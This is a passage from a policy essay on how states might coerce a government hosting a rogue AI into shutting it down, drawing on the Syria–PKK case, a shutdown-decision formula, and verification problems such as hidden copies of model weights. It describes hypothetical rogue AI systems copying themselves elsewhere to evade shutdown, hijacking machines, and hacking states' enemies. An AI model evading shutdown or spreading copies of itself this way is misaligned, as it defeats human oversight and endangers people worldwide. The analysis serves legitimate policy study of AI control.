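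The most dangerous systems may be easier to find than this suggests, because a model capable of great harm would probably need many of the newest chips, at least for now, and few places have them. Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identified hardware. They warn that it is unlikely to work if the system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order. Tests of this so far involve small models and undefended servers, and nobody knows how quickly a frontier model could find enough suitable machines.

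A host might also have more to gain from an AI than Syria had from the PKK. An AI that hacked the host's enemies, ran its companies or paid generously for electricity would be worth keeping. The host would lose these benefits if it acted against the AI, as it would lose American aid in Bapat's model, and unlike Öcalan's value to Syria, the AI's value might keep growing. The host's leaders might also believe that they could control the AI, which would be easy to believe as long as it attacked other countries first.

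Some of the most likely hosts have nuclear weapons. The eleven frontier data centres in the Maryland and Sandia study are all in the United States and China. Nobody could mass troops on China's border and expect the concession Turkey got from Syria, and even Pakistan's much smaller arsenal limited what Washington could threaten after 2001. A state might also switch between coercer and host within weeks. If an American company lost control of a model, China might demand a shutdown and the United States might reply that its courts needed time.

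Verification would be the weakest point. With an armed group, a coercer could at least watch the camps or ask for a list of arrests. The demands on an AI's host would need a ladder of their own. In rising order of cost to the host, it could:

1. Block the system's connections to the outside world.
2. Switch off the machines.
3. Delete the weights and every backup.
4. Hand over its records, so that others can trace the copies.
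5. Let inspectors check its data centres from then on.

A fall in a large site's power use would show that the host had met the second demand, but nothing visible from outside would confirm the third. Someone could keep the 54-gigabyte file on a memory stick and start the model again later. A host that kept a spare copy "for research" would be repeating Syria's trick with the Bekaa camp in 1992 and would be far harder to catch. Schultz's finding that promises without monitoring achieve little would apply even more strongly.

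### Do all governments want it off?

The hopeful argument is that a rogue AI threatens everyone, including its host, so persuasion might be enough. The PKK threatened Turkey and was useful to Syria, but an AI that nobody controls has no loyalty to the country whose chips it uses. Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, compares the coalition it proposes to a defensive military alliance, and points to former rivals and enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stanford FSI also thinks that serious harm across borders could bring national interests closer together, though it describes this as a later possibility.

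The cases from Jordan and Bhutan support part of this. Both governments attacked the groups on their soil when those groups had become dangerous to them. But each of them could remove the danger by its own action, and the host of a widely copied AI could not. Let M be the harm the host expects if the AI really is dangerous, b the probability it puts on that, and s the share of the harm that it can prevent by shutting down its own copies. Leaving foreign threats aside, it acts when

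**s × b × M > D + F + A**

where A is the value of keeping the AI and D and F are the domestic and foreign losses from before. In an invented example, M is 500 and the host would lose 40 by acting. If it has the only copies, s is 1, and it acts as soon as it thinks the danger is more than 8 per cent likely. If it has a tenth of the copies and could prevent only a tenth of the harm, it acts only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. A shared interest can thus leave every government waiting for the others. This is the best argument for a treaty, because a government that knows the others will switch off at the same hour can treat s as close to 1.

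The host may also doubt that the danger is real. In the autumn of 2026 failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. America's homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible. Mullin was 98 per cent certain, however, that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. According to IBTimes UK, officials and companies have reported no evidence of malicious activity. If America had demanded the following week that a government close its data centres, that government could reasonably have asked for proof.

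A coercing state would find it hard to prove quickly that a rogue AI was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as a US National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by AI agents. In four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. They saw rapid attribution as essential, but many thought current capabilities would not be enough. If American officials could not agree about who was attacking, they would struggle to convince a foreign government. The host might suspect that the "rogue AI" was another state's weapon, or that the coercer had lost control of its own system and was blaming somebody else.

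The host state would also suspect the motives behind a demand to switch off its best computers, because complying would weaken it in an economic and military race whether or not there was a rogue AI. Syria expelled Öcalan in 1998 although its leaders suspected Turkey's motives, but he was worth little to them by then, and a country's main data centres would be worth a great deal.

Threats could even make a willing host refuse. Suppose it has the only copies, M is 500, and it would lose 40 by acting, as before. It thinks the danger is 9 per cent likely, so it expects to lose 45 by leaving the AI running and is willing to shut it down. The coercer then threatens sanctions that would make the host lose another 20 if it refuses. If the threat makes the host suspect a trick and lower its estimate of the danger to 3 per cent, it expects refusing to lose it only 15 from the AI and 20 from the sanctions.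 That total of 35 is less than 40, so the host keeps the machines on.

A coercer could reduce these doubts before any emergency. It could share technical evidence early, as the Turkish ambassador did with his list of Öcalan's visitors, and let scientists from countries the host trusts examine it. It could offer the host computing power elsewhere to replace what the host switched off. It could also accept inspections under the same rules as the host, which would make the demand less humiliating, as the FATF's rules did for Pakistan. Accepting inspections would be especially hard for the United States, which would first have to give itself the legal power to shut down its own data centres quickly, then admit foreign inspectors to them.
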